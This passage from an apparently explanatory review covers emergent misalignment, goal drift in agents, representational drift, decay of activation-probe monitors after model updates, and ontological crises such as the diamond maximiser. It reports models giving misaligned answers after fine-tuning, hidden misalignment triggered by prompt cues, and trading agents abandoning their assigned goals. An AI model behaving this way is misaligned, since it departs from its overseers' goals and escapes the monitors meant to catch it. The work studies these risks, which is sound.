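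Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved. So did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The cause therefore seemed to be what the code implied about whoever was supplying it, rather than the code alone.

How often misaligned answers appear depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

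Later work has found both higher and lower rates. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on insecure code, the rate was only 1.8% to 5.2%. With the educational version of the code, it was 4.5% to 8.0%, so the contrast Betley and colleagues found was missing in this model and may have reversed.

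#### Competing explanations

Nadaf compares two explanations for why training a model to write insecure code also changes its unrelated behaviour. In the first, the model treats the training examples as evidence about the kind of character it is playing, and a character that gives people insecure code without telling them is probably bad in other ways too. In the second, the broader effect is a by-product of optimisation, because the weight changes that produce insecure code also affect other behaviour.

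Nadaf gave an ordinary, well-behaved model the same answers to read under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity picked out a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subject areas. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing activity along those directions. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When the same activity was added to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice, as many as 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

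These results suggest that fine-tuning made use of something already in the model. If a character that a model can play counts as a motive, that would be more like reweighting existing motives than creating a new one. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the intervention might have kept it from learning anything harmful that could spread. The work is a single-author preprint that tested one model, although Nadaf cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same operation reduced misalignment at two other model sizes.

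Forgetting may also contribute. If fine-tuning overwrites earlier safety training, the model may return to habits from pre-training, which exposed it to many examples of bad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. The result for upvoted answers fits the forgetting explanation, because it is hard to see how good chemistry answers could give a model evidence of bad character.

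Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment generally increased as models learned the narrow task better. It varied across questions, and a model's internal activity when reading a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in its scores afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason misalignment spreads is still contested. It also criticises standard tests for measuring a model only once, which mixes problems caused by fine-tuning with problems that were already there. Its benchmark compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misbehaviour, and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

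#### How far the change reverses

Some of what looked like a change in values in one experiment depended on the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misaligned answers that the risky advice had caused, and a second round of risky advice did not bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the recovered model again.

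Recovery can also be incomplete without ordinary tests showing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When an added instruction made it write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the original coding data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the unmodified model. The later training had removed nearly all of the old behaviour, but a trace remained.

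Mixing good and bad data from the start worked much less well. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers on the usual tests, but 22.3% with the Python instruction. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

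Prompt cues also weaken one of the original controls, in which models were trained on "educational" insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way looked fine on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. A developer who tests a model before and after training could therefore miss a change that appears only in situations similar to the training data.

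### Drift within a single task

Arike and colleagues had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the instructions at the start of a model's input, gave the model a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Over the following simulated quarters, the model received news stories about more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These gave the model reasons to pursue a competing goal but no instruction to adopt it.

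Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing the agent's investments with and without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The four models, released in 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure was environmental, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was environmental and the pressure was to make a profit. A prompt emphasizing that the assigned goal was the agent's one and only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The pressuring messages that caused the most drift appealed to the models' training to be helpful and harmless, for example by describing the needs of pensioners.

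A second version tested whether agents would come to treat a means as an end. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. The longer the agents pursued profit, the worse they did afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 runs, although under the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the ones it already had. Most agents were worse at selling old holdings than at buying new ones correctly.

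Imitation may explain this better than a lasting motive like that of Allport's miser, who kept saving after poverty had ended. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The models seemed to continue whatever pattern was in their earlier replies. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copied the random strings and failed to trade also received a high drift score, even though it did not appear to be pursuing profit.

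Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, all of these newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did not.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and gave its complete record to a newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini often identified the correct goal without fully pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the trading experiments of this kind.

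Some of this may be confusion about the task. In one variant, many models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. GPT-5-mini did well when the prompt explicitly told it to reinvest existing holdings and had trouble when it did not. A high score can therefore come from an unclear instruction as well as an abandoned goal.

The inherited drift was also weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from an agent that had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices made recovery easier. The score measures any departure from the assigned goal, even though many people would consider an agent that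 drifted here to be behaving better than one that followed its instructions.

This kind of drift arises from the model's input, whereas drift in training changes the weights and so carries over into every later conversation. During a task, the model computes each action from its instructions and everything added to its input since. A new session with the same weights and a clean input therefore starts without the drift. In the notation used earlier, f and g stay the same while x, the situation, grows to include a long record of off-goal behaviour.

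Deleting or correcting the record can help an agent that is copying it, but a model that has learned an opinion from 10,000 training examples has no such record to correct. An agent that saves notes could still carry its drift into the next task, and developers who fine-tune a model on records of drifting agents could train the drift into its weights.

### Expressed values, conduct and motives

None of these experiments measured a motive directly. Bhatia and colleagues classified written answers, and Liu and colleagues counted choices on a survey. The work on emergent misalignment mostly relies on one model's ratings of another's replies. Arike and colleagues recorded simulated trades and explicitly make no claims about the agents' internal states. They also tested only goals given in a prompt, not goals the models might have acquired in training.

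Trades are better evidence of an agent's goals than survey answers are. An agent that moves a fund from clean companies to polluting ones has changed what it promotes within the simulation, so its effective goal has changed, whatever the cause. Arike and colleagues also asked agents at the end of their runs what goal they were pursuing, and the models with the highest drift scores were the most likely to name the wrong one. This is some further evidence that their goals had changed, but an agent could infer that profit was the goal from reading a long record of its own profit-seeking.

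Survey answers are less closely connected to conduct. When Liu and colleagues gave their models three standard tests of social bias, the results did not consistently match the changes in opinion. Models with the same survey score can also respond very differently to pressure, depending on how they reached that score. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other group's answer. Among models that ended up neutral after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 58% of the questions where a switch was possible, while those that had started out partisan switched on 7% or fewer.

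A stronger test of whether a model's motives have changed would start by checking whether it pursues a goal flexibly, which distinguishes goals from habits. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model express support for immigration. Researchers could give copies from before and after training the same long task, such as distributing a charity's budget, without asking for an opinion. If the later copy favoured groups that help immigrants, researchers could remove that option and see whether it found another way to help them, even if it did its assigned task less well as a result. A model that had learned only to write supportive answers would not be expected to do this. The trading simulations did not test this, because the agents always had simple tools for buying either type of share.

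The researchers would also have to exclude other explanations. Training a third copy on harmless data of the same length and style would show how much of the change came from forgetting or from superficial features of the data. Repeating the task without cues from the training data would show whether the new behaviour depends on them. The researchers would also need to check whether the model's concepts had changed. A model that starts recommending risky investments might no longer give weight to protecting the customer's savings, or it might now classify those investments as safe. Comparing its risk ratings for various investments before and after training could help distinguish these explanations, provided that the ratings also predict its choices.

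Evidence from inside the model could strengthen the case further. Nadaf's experiment comes closest to providing it, because changing one small part of a model's activity altered its answers on many subjects. To connect that part with a motive, researchers would need to show that it also guides the model's choices over long tasks, including tasks where the model must find a new way to reach the same result. They would also need to change it without destroying the model's ability to understand the task. Nadaf's intervention prevented broad misalignment but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not separate the two effects.

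## Representational drift in the neural code: new patterns, same behaviour

To find signs of a changed motive inside a network, researchers need to recognise the same concept in its activity before and after further learning. This is difficult if the patterns that represent the concept keep changing for other reasons. Such changes are common in animal brains, and neuroscientists call them representational drift. Artificial networks show similar changes, which can disable safety tools that read a model's internal activity.

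### What counts as drift

Van der Veldt and colleagues define drift relative to a task, by which they mean any group of inputs that a system makes decisions about, such as images to classify or places in a maze. In their simplified network, the activity of layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) × w(l) + ε,

where w(l) stands for the connection weights from the layer below and ε for noise that averages out over time. Drift comes from lasting changes in w(l), whereas ε alone causes only temporary fluctuations. The table compares drift with the other changes that their definition excludes.

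| | Internal activity | Performance on the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | Moves further and further from its starting point | Stays the same |
| **Reverting noise** | Fluctuates around the same pattern | Stays the same |
| **Learning** | Changes | Improves |
| **Forgetting** | Changes | Deteriorates |

Two recordings are not enough to tell drift from noise. Suppose neural activity has a similarity of 0.7 to the first recording after a week. If the similarity is still 0.7 after two months, the activity is probably fluctuating around a fixed pattern. If it has dropped to 0.4, the changes have accumulated. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore recommend recording many sessions over a long period. They also acknowledge that some of the measured change may come from differences in the animal's sensory input and behaviour, which are rarely identical on two occasions.

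### A changing map of a familiar maze

One of the best-known examples comes from a 2017 study by Laura Driscoll and colleagues. They trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where a visual cue at the start showed whether to turn left or right for a reward. Over about a month, they recorded hundreds of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning and navigation. They used calcium imaging, in which active neurons fluoresce under a microscope.

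On any one day, different neurons fired at different points in the maze, so together they covered its whole length. Weeks later, the same neurons no longer fired in the same sequence, but the researchers could always find another set that covered the maze. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning changed that tuning within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days. The mice kept performing the task as well as before.

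Rule and colleagues reanalysed these recordings to test whether another part of the brain could still get reliable information from such changeable cells. They used a linear decoder, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. A single neuron with input from a few hundred cells could do roughly the same. With weights fitted to one day's recordings, the decoder estimated the mouse's position that day with an average error of 47 cm, compared with about 150 cm for guessing.

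These weights worked less well the further away the test day was. However, a single set of weights fitted to several days at once was only slightly worse than separate weights for each day, and substantially better than it would have been if the code had drifted at random. Letting the weights change by about 12–25% per session was enough to match the performance of the separate weights. A readout with fixed weights could therefore estimate the mouse's position fairly well for some time, but the weights needed modest adjustments to stay accurate.

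### Why a readout survives some changes

A change in the neural code can harm a fixed readout or have no effect on it. Suppose two neurons represent a concept with the activity (1, 0), and a readout has the weights (1, 0). The reading is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If the code rotates by 60 degrees, to about (0.5, 0.87), the reading falls to 0.5. If the code instead moves to (1, 0.8), it rotates by 39 degrees, but the reading is still 1 because the readout gives the second neuron no weight. A large rotation therefore does not necessarily impair a readout.

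A readout's null space is the set of directions it ignores. In the mice, drift mainly followed the directions in which the neurons' activity already varied within a session. It overlapped much less with the directions that carried information about behaviour, though still more than expected by chance. This helps explain why the fixed decoders declined gradually instead of failing at once.

A readout can also follow the code by continuing to learn. Rule and colleagues simulated this with the least-mean-squares rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the readout's error and the activity of the corresponding neuron:

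w ← w + η(target − w·z)z.

Here z is the neurons' activity, w·z is the reading and η is the learning rate. After the 60-degree rotation, the reading is 0.5 and the correct answer is 1. With η = 0.5, the first correction changes the weights from (1, 0) to about (1.13, 0.22), which raises the reading to 0.75. The next raises it to 0.875. If the code rotates slowly, small corrections like these can keep up. In recordings from one mouse over 12 days, a decoder updated by this rule could estimate the animal's movements about as accurately as one fitted to all the days together.

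This method needs a supply of correct answers, which Rule and colleagues took from their record of the mouse's movements. A brain would need another source of correction, such as what the animal sees when it reaches the end of the maze.

Whether a readout is fixed or keeps learning also matters for goals. If an agent's motivation system were a fixed readout, the 60-degree rotation would halve the value it assigned to something that had not changed, and the agent might stop pursuing it. A motivation system that kept learning could adjust as the code drifted, but any error in the signal that corrected it could change the agent's values.

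### Possible causes of drift

Most explanations of drift involve changes in the connections between neurons. Synapses form and disappear constantly, even when an animal has nothing new to learn. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that this turnover alone would gradually erase what the animal knows, so they suggest that drift also reflects learning processes that repair the damage. Each repair can restore the behaviour with a slightly different pattern of activity.

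Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose a simpler cause, a change in how easily individual neurons fire. They simulated six neurons that inhibit one another while jointly tracking a signal. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it fires less and so inhibits its neighbours less. The neighbours start responding to inputs that the weakened neuron used to handle, and their preferred inputs shift towards its own. The connections stay the same, and the network's built-in readout still tracks the signal because the neighbours compensate for the weakened neuron's reduced firing.

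In a larger simulation with 2,592 neurons, random changes in excitability reproduced several experimental results, including the rate at which neurons start and stop taking part in the code. A decoder fitted to one simulated day performed poorly on later days, although the network's own readout remained accurate. This weakens the case that the brain must keep relearning its readout, because a decoder that researchers fit to recordings is an estimate of how the brain might read its neurons, and it can fail while the brain's actual readout still works.

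The proposal can be tested because excitability can shift a neuron's preferred input only so far, so the shifts should cluster around zero. In a comparison network whose connections changed with some random noise, the preferences eventually spread evenly over all angles. Haimerl and Machens say their prediction matches recordings from monkey motor cortex, although their simulation had more neurons with almost no change than the recordings did. Their evidence comes from simulations reported in a preprint. If excitability only fluctuates around an average, the resulting changes might also count as reverting noise under van der Veldt and colleagues' definition, once recordings are long enough to show that the changes stop accumulating.

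#### Changes in what the animal looks at

Some measured drift may reflect changes in where people look rather than changes in the neural code. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eye movements of 14 adults who viewed photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. When a photograph was repeated, people concentrated on a smaller part of it, and the places they looked at differed more between sessions that were further apart.

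Yuan and colleagues then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less, and fed the results to an artificial vision network with fixed weights. At every processing stage they examined, the network's activity differed more between sessions that were further apart. This is not drift by van der Veldt and colleagues' definition, because the input had changed, but a researcher who assumed that the person had received the same input each time could mistake it for drift.

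This objection may help explain an earlier result. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) showed mice the same moving stripes and the same 30-second film every week for five to seven weeks. They compared how consistently each neuron responded within a session (a) and between sessions (b), using the index (a − b)/(a + b). The index is 0 for a perfectly stable neuron and 0.33 for a neuron with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. Responses to the film drifted significantly more than responses to the stripes, even in neurons that responded to both. Of the neurons tuned to the stripes' orientation, 96% stayed within one step of their original preference.

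Yuan and colleagues argue that complex scenes give animals more to explore, so their gaze can change more. Marks and Goard report that eye movements could not account for their result. They suspect that the responses to stripes are stable because neurons that prefer the same orientation are strongly connected. Yuan and colleagues reply that studies of mice watching films often leave out gaze or reduce it to an average pupil position for each session, which could miss the relevant changes.

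Neither side has settled the matter. Yuan and colleagues recorded no neurons, and people freely exploring photographs may move their eyes differently from mice with their heads held still. But they cite work in which accounting for running speed and pupil size reduced the measured drift in several brain areas. Recording gaze and neural activity together for weeks would show how much drift remains after accounting for where the animal looked.

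### Codes that barely change

Some neural codes are very stable. Van der Veldt and colleagues mention bats whose neurons keep the same spatial tuning on fixed flight routes, and monkeys whose face-selective neurons keep their preferences for months. Across the brain, drift appears to be fastest in the hippocampus, which forms new memories quickly, and slower in areas close to sensory input or movement control.

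In zebra finches, the amount of drift can vary even within one brain region. An adult male sings a single song with very little variation, and the neurons that control its timing hardly drift when he performs it. The same region can drift when he practises alone or after he sleeps, when the brain is more active in learning. In mice, revisiting the same environment also causes faster drift than the passage of time alone.

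Individual neurons also differ in how much their tuning drifts. Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026), in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, reanalysed the maze recordings and the recordings of mice watching stripes and films. They measured redundancy, the information about a place or image that a neuron shares with other neurons. Neurons with higher redundancy generally had more stable tuning, even after allowing for how strongly they were tuned. The relationship was less clear for the mouse's heading in the maze. The researchers suggest that the stable neurons may respond to features that matter in many situations, but their analysis is correlational and does not identify what keeps these neurons stable.

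### Drift and the ability to learn something new

If drift comes partly from learning, the way a system protects old knowledge should affect how much it drifts. Van der Veldt and colleagues predicted that drift would occur only under methods that leave a network's weights free to change. Si and Qin (2026) tested this prediction in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* by training artificial networks on one task after another. After each task, they gave each network the same examples from the first task and measured how its internal activity had changed.

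Researchers trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step, on 18 tasks modelled on psychology experiments, such as responding towards or away from a signal. Without a method to protect earlier tasks, learning a new one largely overwrote them. With replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training, accuracy was at least 0.95 except for brief dips when a new task conflicted with an old one.

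Even so, the activity for the first task kept changing. The correlation between full activity patterns was only 0.59 for the checkpoints that were furthest apart. It was somewhat higher for each unit's average activity (about 0.63) and lower for the timing of that activity within a trial (about 0.43). This is a change of code in the strict sense, since the examples were the same each time and performance hardly changed.

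Si and Qin also trained image networks on 20 tasks, each with five kinds of object to tell apart. Replay again preserved performance on the early tasks while the internal patterns drifted, more in later layers than in early ones. The similarities between the activity patterns for different images changed much less than the activity for any single image, so the networks kept much of the structure of their code.

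Another method, elastic weight consolidation, limits changes to the weights that were most important for earlier tasks. At the strength tested, it nearly froze the network's representations, and the network then learned later tasks poorly. With a third method, which trains the network to keep giving its old outputs, the code drifted more than with elastic weight consolidation but less than with replay.

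The clearest test of the trade-off kept replay and added a penalty for moving the first task's representation away from its original pattern. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but they lowered accuracy on new tasks. The penalty had little apparent benefit because replay was already protecting the first task. Anchoring representations in this way is also a possible safety method, so the lower accuracy on new tasks could matter for AI systems that have to keep learning.

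Si and Qin caution that the penalty may have blocked useful changes for reasons unrelated to drift in brains, and that a better form of anchoring might do less harm. Drift could help a network learn, or it could be an unavoidable side effect of the weight changes that learning requires. Van der Veldt and colleagues favour the side-effect explanation.

The experiments have other limits. During testing, the networks were always given the identity of the task, which makes the problem easier. Si and Qin did not match the methods for how much the networks learned or remembered, so the results do not rank the methods. Weight anchoring and output matching did not work reliably enough in the recurrent networks to compare them there. Si and Qin also never varied the order of the tasks.

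Later work suggests that the harm from anchoring depends on which changes it blocks. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of directions in which image networks' representations moved while learning their second task. In later training, the representations moved more along these directions than along comparable random ones. When two copies of a network learned different second tasks and then received identical training, each copy's later changes tended to follow the directions set by its own history.

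Deng and colleagues then penalised movement in the favoured directions. This slowed new learning more than penalising random directions did, even after they adjusted the penalties to suppress a similar amount of movement. The effects on old tasks were less consistent. The results suggest that a method could limit drift while slowing new learning less if it left these directions free. However, the experiments covered only image networks and short sequences of four or five tasks.

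### Do probes still work after further training?

The fixed-readout problem also arises in AI safety. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activity. If developers train a probe on one version of a model and keep using it as the model changes, the probe is a fixed readout of a code that may drift.

Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then ran 2,520 tests of the probes after 12 kinds of update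 to the models.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of tests. Fine-tuning reduced it by that much in 43–54% of tests, depending on the method. Drops of this size affected 57% of the probes for personal information but only 8% of those for requests the model should refuse. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there in a different form.

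Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by running the same inputs through both versions of the model and finding a transformation that converts the new activity back into the old code. In the two-neuron example, this would mean rotating (0.5, 0.87) back to (1, 0) before applying the old weights. The method repaired all 111 failing cases in a smaller set of tests.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found an even faster decline in models that were still training. Probes fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the new activity to match the old activity recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A more flexible transformation, which could also stretch and shift the activity, recovered all of it.

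#### Evidence that probes transfer

Tsatsos (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on text from a stronger model. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

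The probes still worked even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only change, and each class of prompts formed an equally wide, round cloud, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the classes after a rotation of θ, or 87% for 30 degrees. That loss would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probes do not measure, like the move from (1, 0) to (1, 0.8).

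Differences in the tests explain some of the disagreement with Duan. Duan's most durable probes, which detected requests the model should refuse, also used XSTest. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe using the training prompts, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers, including some where probes may have been more fragile. Tsatsos found similar transfer on a second set of prompts, but three of the four probes started with an AUC below 0.75 on that set, too low to qualify for Duan's study.

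The choice of prompts cannot be the whole explanation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes performed worse on XSTest after models were fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, while quantisation alone had no comparable effect. Describing each input by its similarity to a common set of reference examples, instead of by the model's raw activity, substantially reduced this decline.

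A probe's AUC can also stay stable while its errors at a fixed threshold change, which matters because a working monitor flags requests that score above a threshold. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes on the base models flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38–68%. The probes still ranked requests about as well as before, but a given score no longer indicated the same likelihood of harm, so developers would need to reset the threshold even where they could keep the probe.

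#### A stable probe and a changed answer

Duan and Tsatsos studied the models' internal codes but did not test whether their behaviour had stayed the same, so the results do not meet the full definition of drift. A model can also change its answers while a probe keeps working, because the model may use the information differently from the probe.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. When asked whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, the models often ranked the two groups backwards, although probes separated them well. On average, post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference. Post-training improved several models' answers on a second task, which was to judge whether statements containing negations were true. Probe accuracy on this task was perfect or nearly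 perfect in every model before and after post-training.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at identifying who wrote newspaper and textbook passages, but it reversed its judgements of chat messages. Probe readings of the model's activity while it processed the texts changed little, so a developer who checked only the probes would have missed the change in the answers.

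## Representational drift in concepts: when a fixed goal comes to cover different things

After Laubrock fine-tuned a model on labelled news texts, the model reversed its judgements about which chat messages came from people and which from an AI. If its goal had been to delete messages written by an AI, the same goal would have led it to delete different messages, because its concept of "written by an AI" had changed.

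A concept's meaning can change whether or not the neural pattern that represents it changes. For example, a robot might have two neurons and represent "pet" with the pattern (1, 0).

| | Pattern for "pet" | Animals that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| **At first** | (1, 0) | Dogs |
| **Change of code** | (0, 1) | Dogs |
| **Change of meaning** | (1, 0) | Dogs and cows |
| **Both** | (0, 1) | Dogs and cows |

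The robot still treats the same animals as pets if only the code changes and whatever reads the pattern has adjusted to it. If only the meaning changes, the pattern for "pet" stays the same, so an engineer has to check which animals produce it to notice the change.

### A rule that stays the same

Suppose the robot must divide 100 units of care equally among its owner's pets. The owner has ten dogs, so each dog gets 10 units. The robot then reads about animal minds and decides that the owner's 90 cows are pets too. The care is now split among 100 pets, so each gets 1 unit. The dogs' combined share has dropped from 100 units to 10, although the robot still follows the same rule.

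The damage depends on how the owner phrased the goal. If the rule had been to give every pet 10 units of care, the dogs would have lost nothing, but the robot would now need 1,000 units. It might take the extra 900 from something else the owner values.

The effect on the dogs is the same as if the robot had come to value them less. Removing the cows would distinguish the two cases. A robot that had only widened its category would go back to giving each dog 10 units, while a robot that had come to value dogs less would keep neglecting them.

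### When an agent replaces its theory of the world

A category can gain or lose members while the agent's general picture of the world stays the same. A harder problem arises when the agent discards the theory in which its programmers stated the goal. AI researchers call the agent's account of what exists its ontology. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this problem with the diamond maximiser, an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

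Diamond seems an easy goal to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose a machine's programmers know about atoms but not what atoms contain. In the machine's model of the world, each carbon atom is a basic object, written as a 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers write a rule that counts every 6 whose list is exactly four 6s.

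The machine then observes experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. If it adopts the new physics, its model no longer contains any basic objects labelled 6. The rule therefore gives every possible future a score of zero, and the machine has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

Arbital considers a stranger version, in which the machine can represent only universes built from indivisible atoms. Its simplest explanation for the experiments is then that an enormous computer, itself built from such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the machine's camera. The machine would try to make diamonds in the supposed universe outside that computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in the real one.

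A person in the same position would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says nobody has a formula for it. Even if the physics were correct, the programmers might not know which part of a model that the machine had learned for itself stood for diamond.

A realistic machine would have trouble applying its goal long before it discovered new physics. It could not track every atom, so it would describe the world at several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If it then found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, its goal could lose its connection to them as completely as after a scientific revolution.

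A commenter on the page objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so simple that people are tempted to define it by hand, which nobody would do with a goal that mattered. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned a word's meaning from experience could use the same ability to update it when its model of physics changed. This is a good reply to the version with the list of 6s, and it fits today's neural networks, whose developers do not write goals as counting rules.

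The reply doesn't show that the updated meaning will be the one people wanted. A reader of *The alignment stability problem* similarly claimed that the problem is more or less solved if an agent learns its values from people. Herd answered that the agent's interpretation of those values could still change as it kept learning.

### De Blanc's method of translation

A method for carrying a goal from one theory to another already existed in 2011. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc assumed that the agent has an old model, a new model and a function U that gives a value to each state of the old one. He looked for a map φ that matches each state of the new model with the old states it most resembles, as a set of probabilities. The value of a new state s is then

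U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

where the sum covers every old state o. If s resembles two old states equally, it gets the average of their values.

The difficulty lies in choosing φ. De Blanc's idea was that two models of the same world should be able to stand in for each other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its present state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. That requires a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. The agent chooses φ and ψ together to minimise

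Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the probabilities of what the agent will see in each state. D measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero when they match exactly.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that can move left or right along a corridor and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the last one. It then learns there are five. The table shows the best map from ten runs of a search program, rounded to two decimal places, with the values that follow from it. The last column adds a goal that de Blanc did not consider.

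| New square | Old squares it resembles | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the answer most people would expect for the original goal, since the agent still heads for the right-hand end. With the other goal, the agent abandons the third square and goes to the fourth. This makes sense if the programmers chose the third square because it was next to the end, but it is wrong if they chose it because it was two steps from the entrance on the left. U contains only the square's value, not the reason for it, so no map between the models can determine which square the agent should go to.

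The map also ignores distinctions that have no counterpart in the old model. Suppose the old model has a single state for "a rabbit is in the garden", while the new one separates real rabbits from perfect robotic copies. If both new states resemble the old one equally, they inherit the same value. An owner who cares about rabbits would want the agent to treat the new distinction as important, but the method provides no way to specify this.

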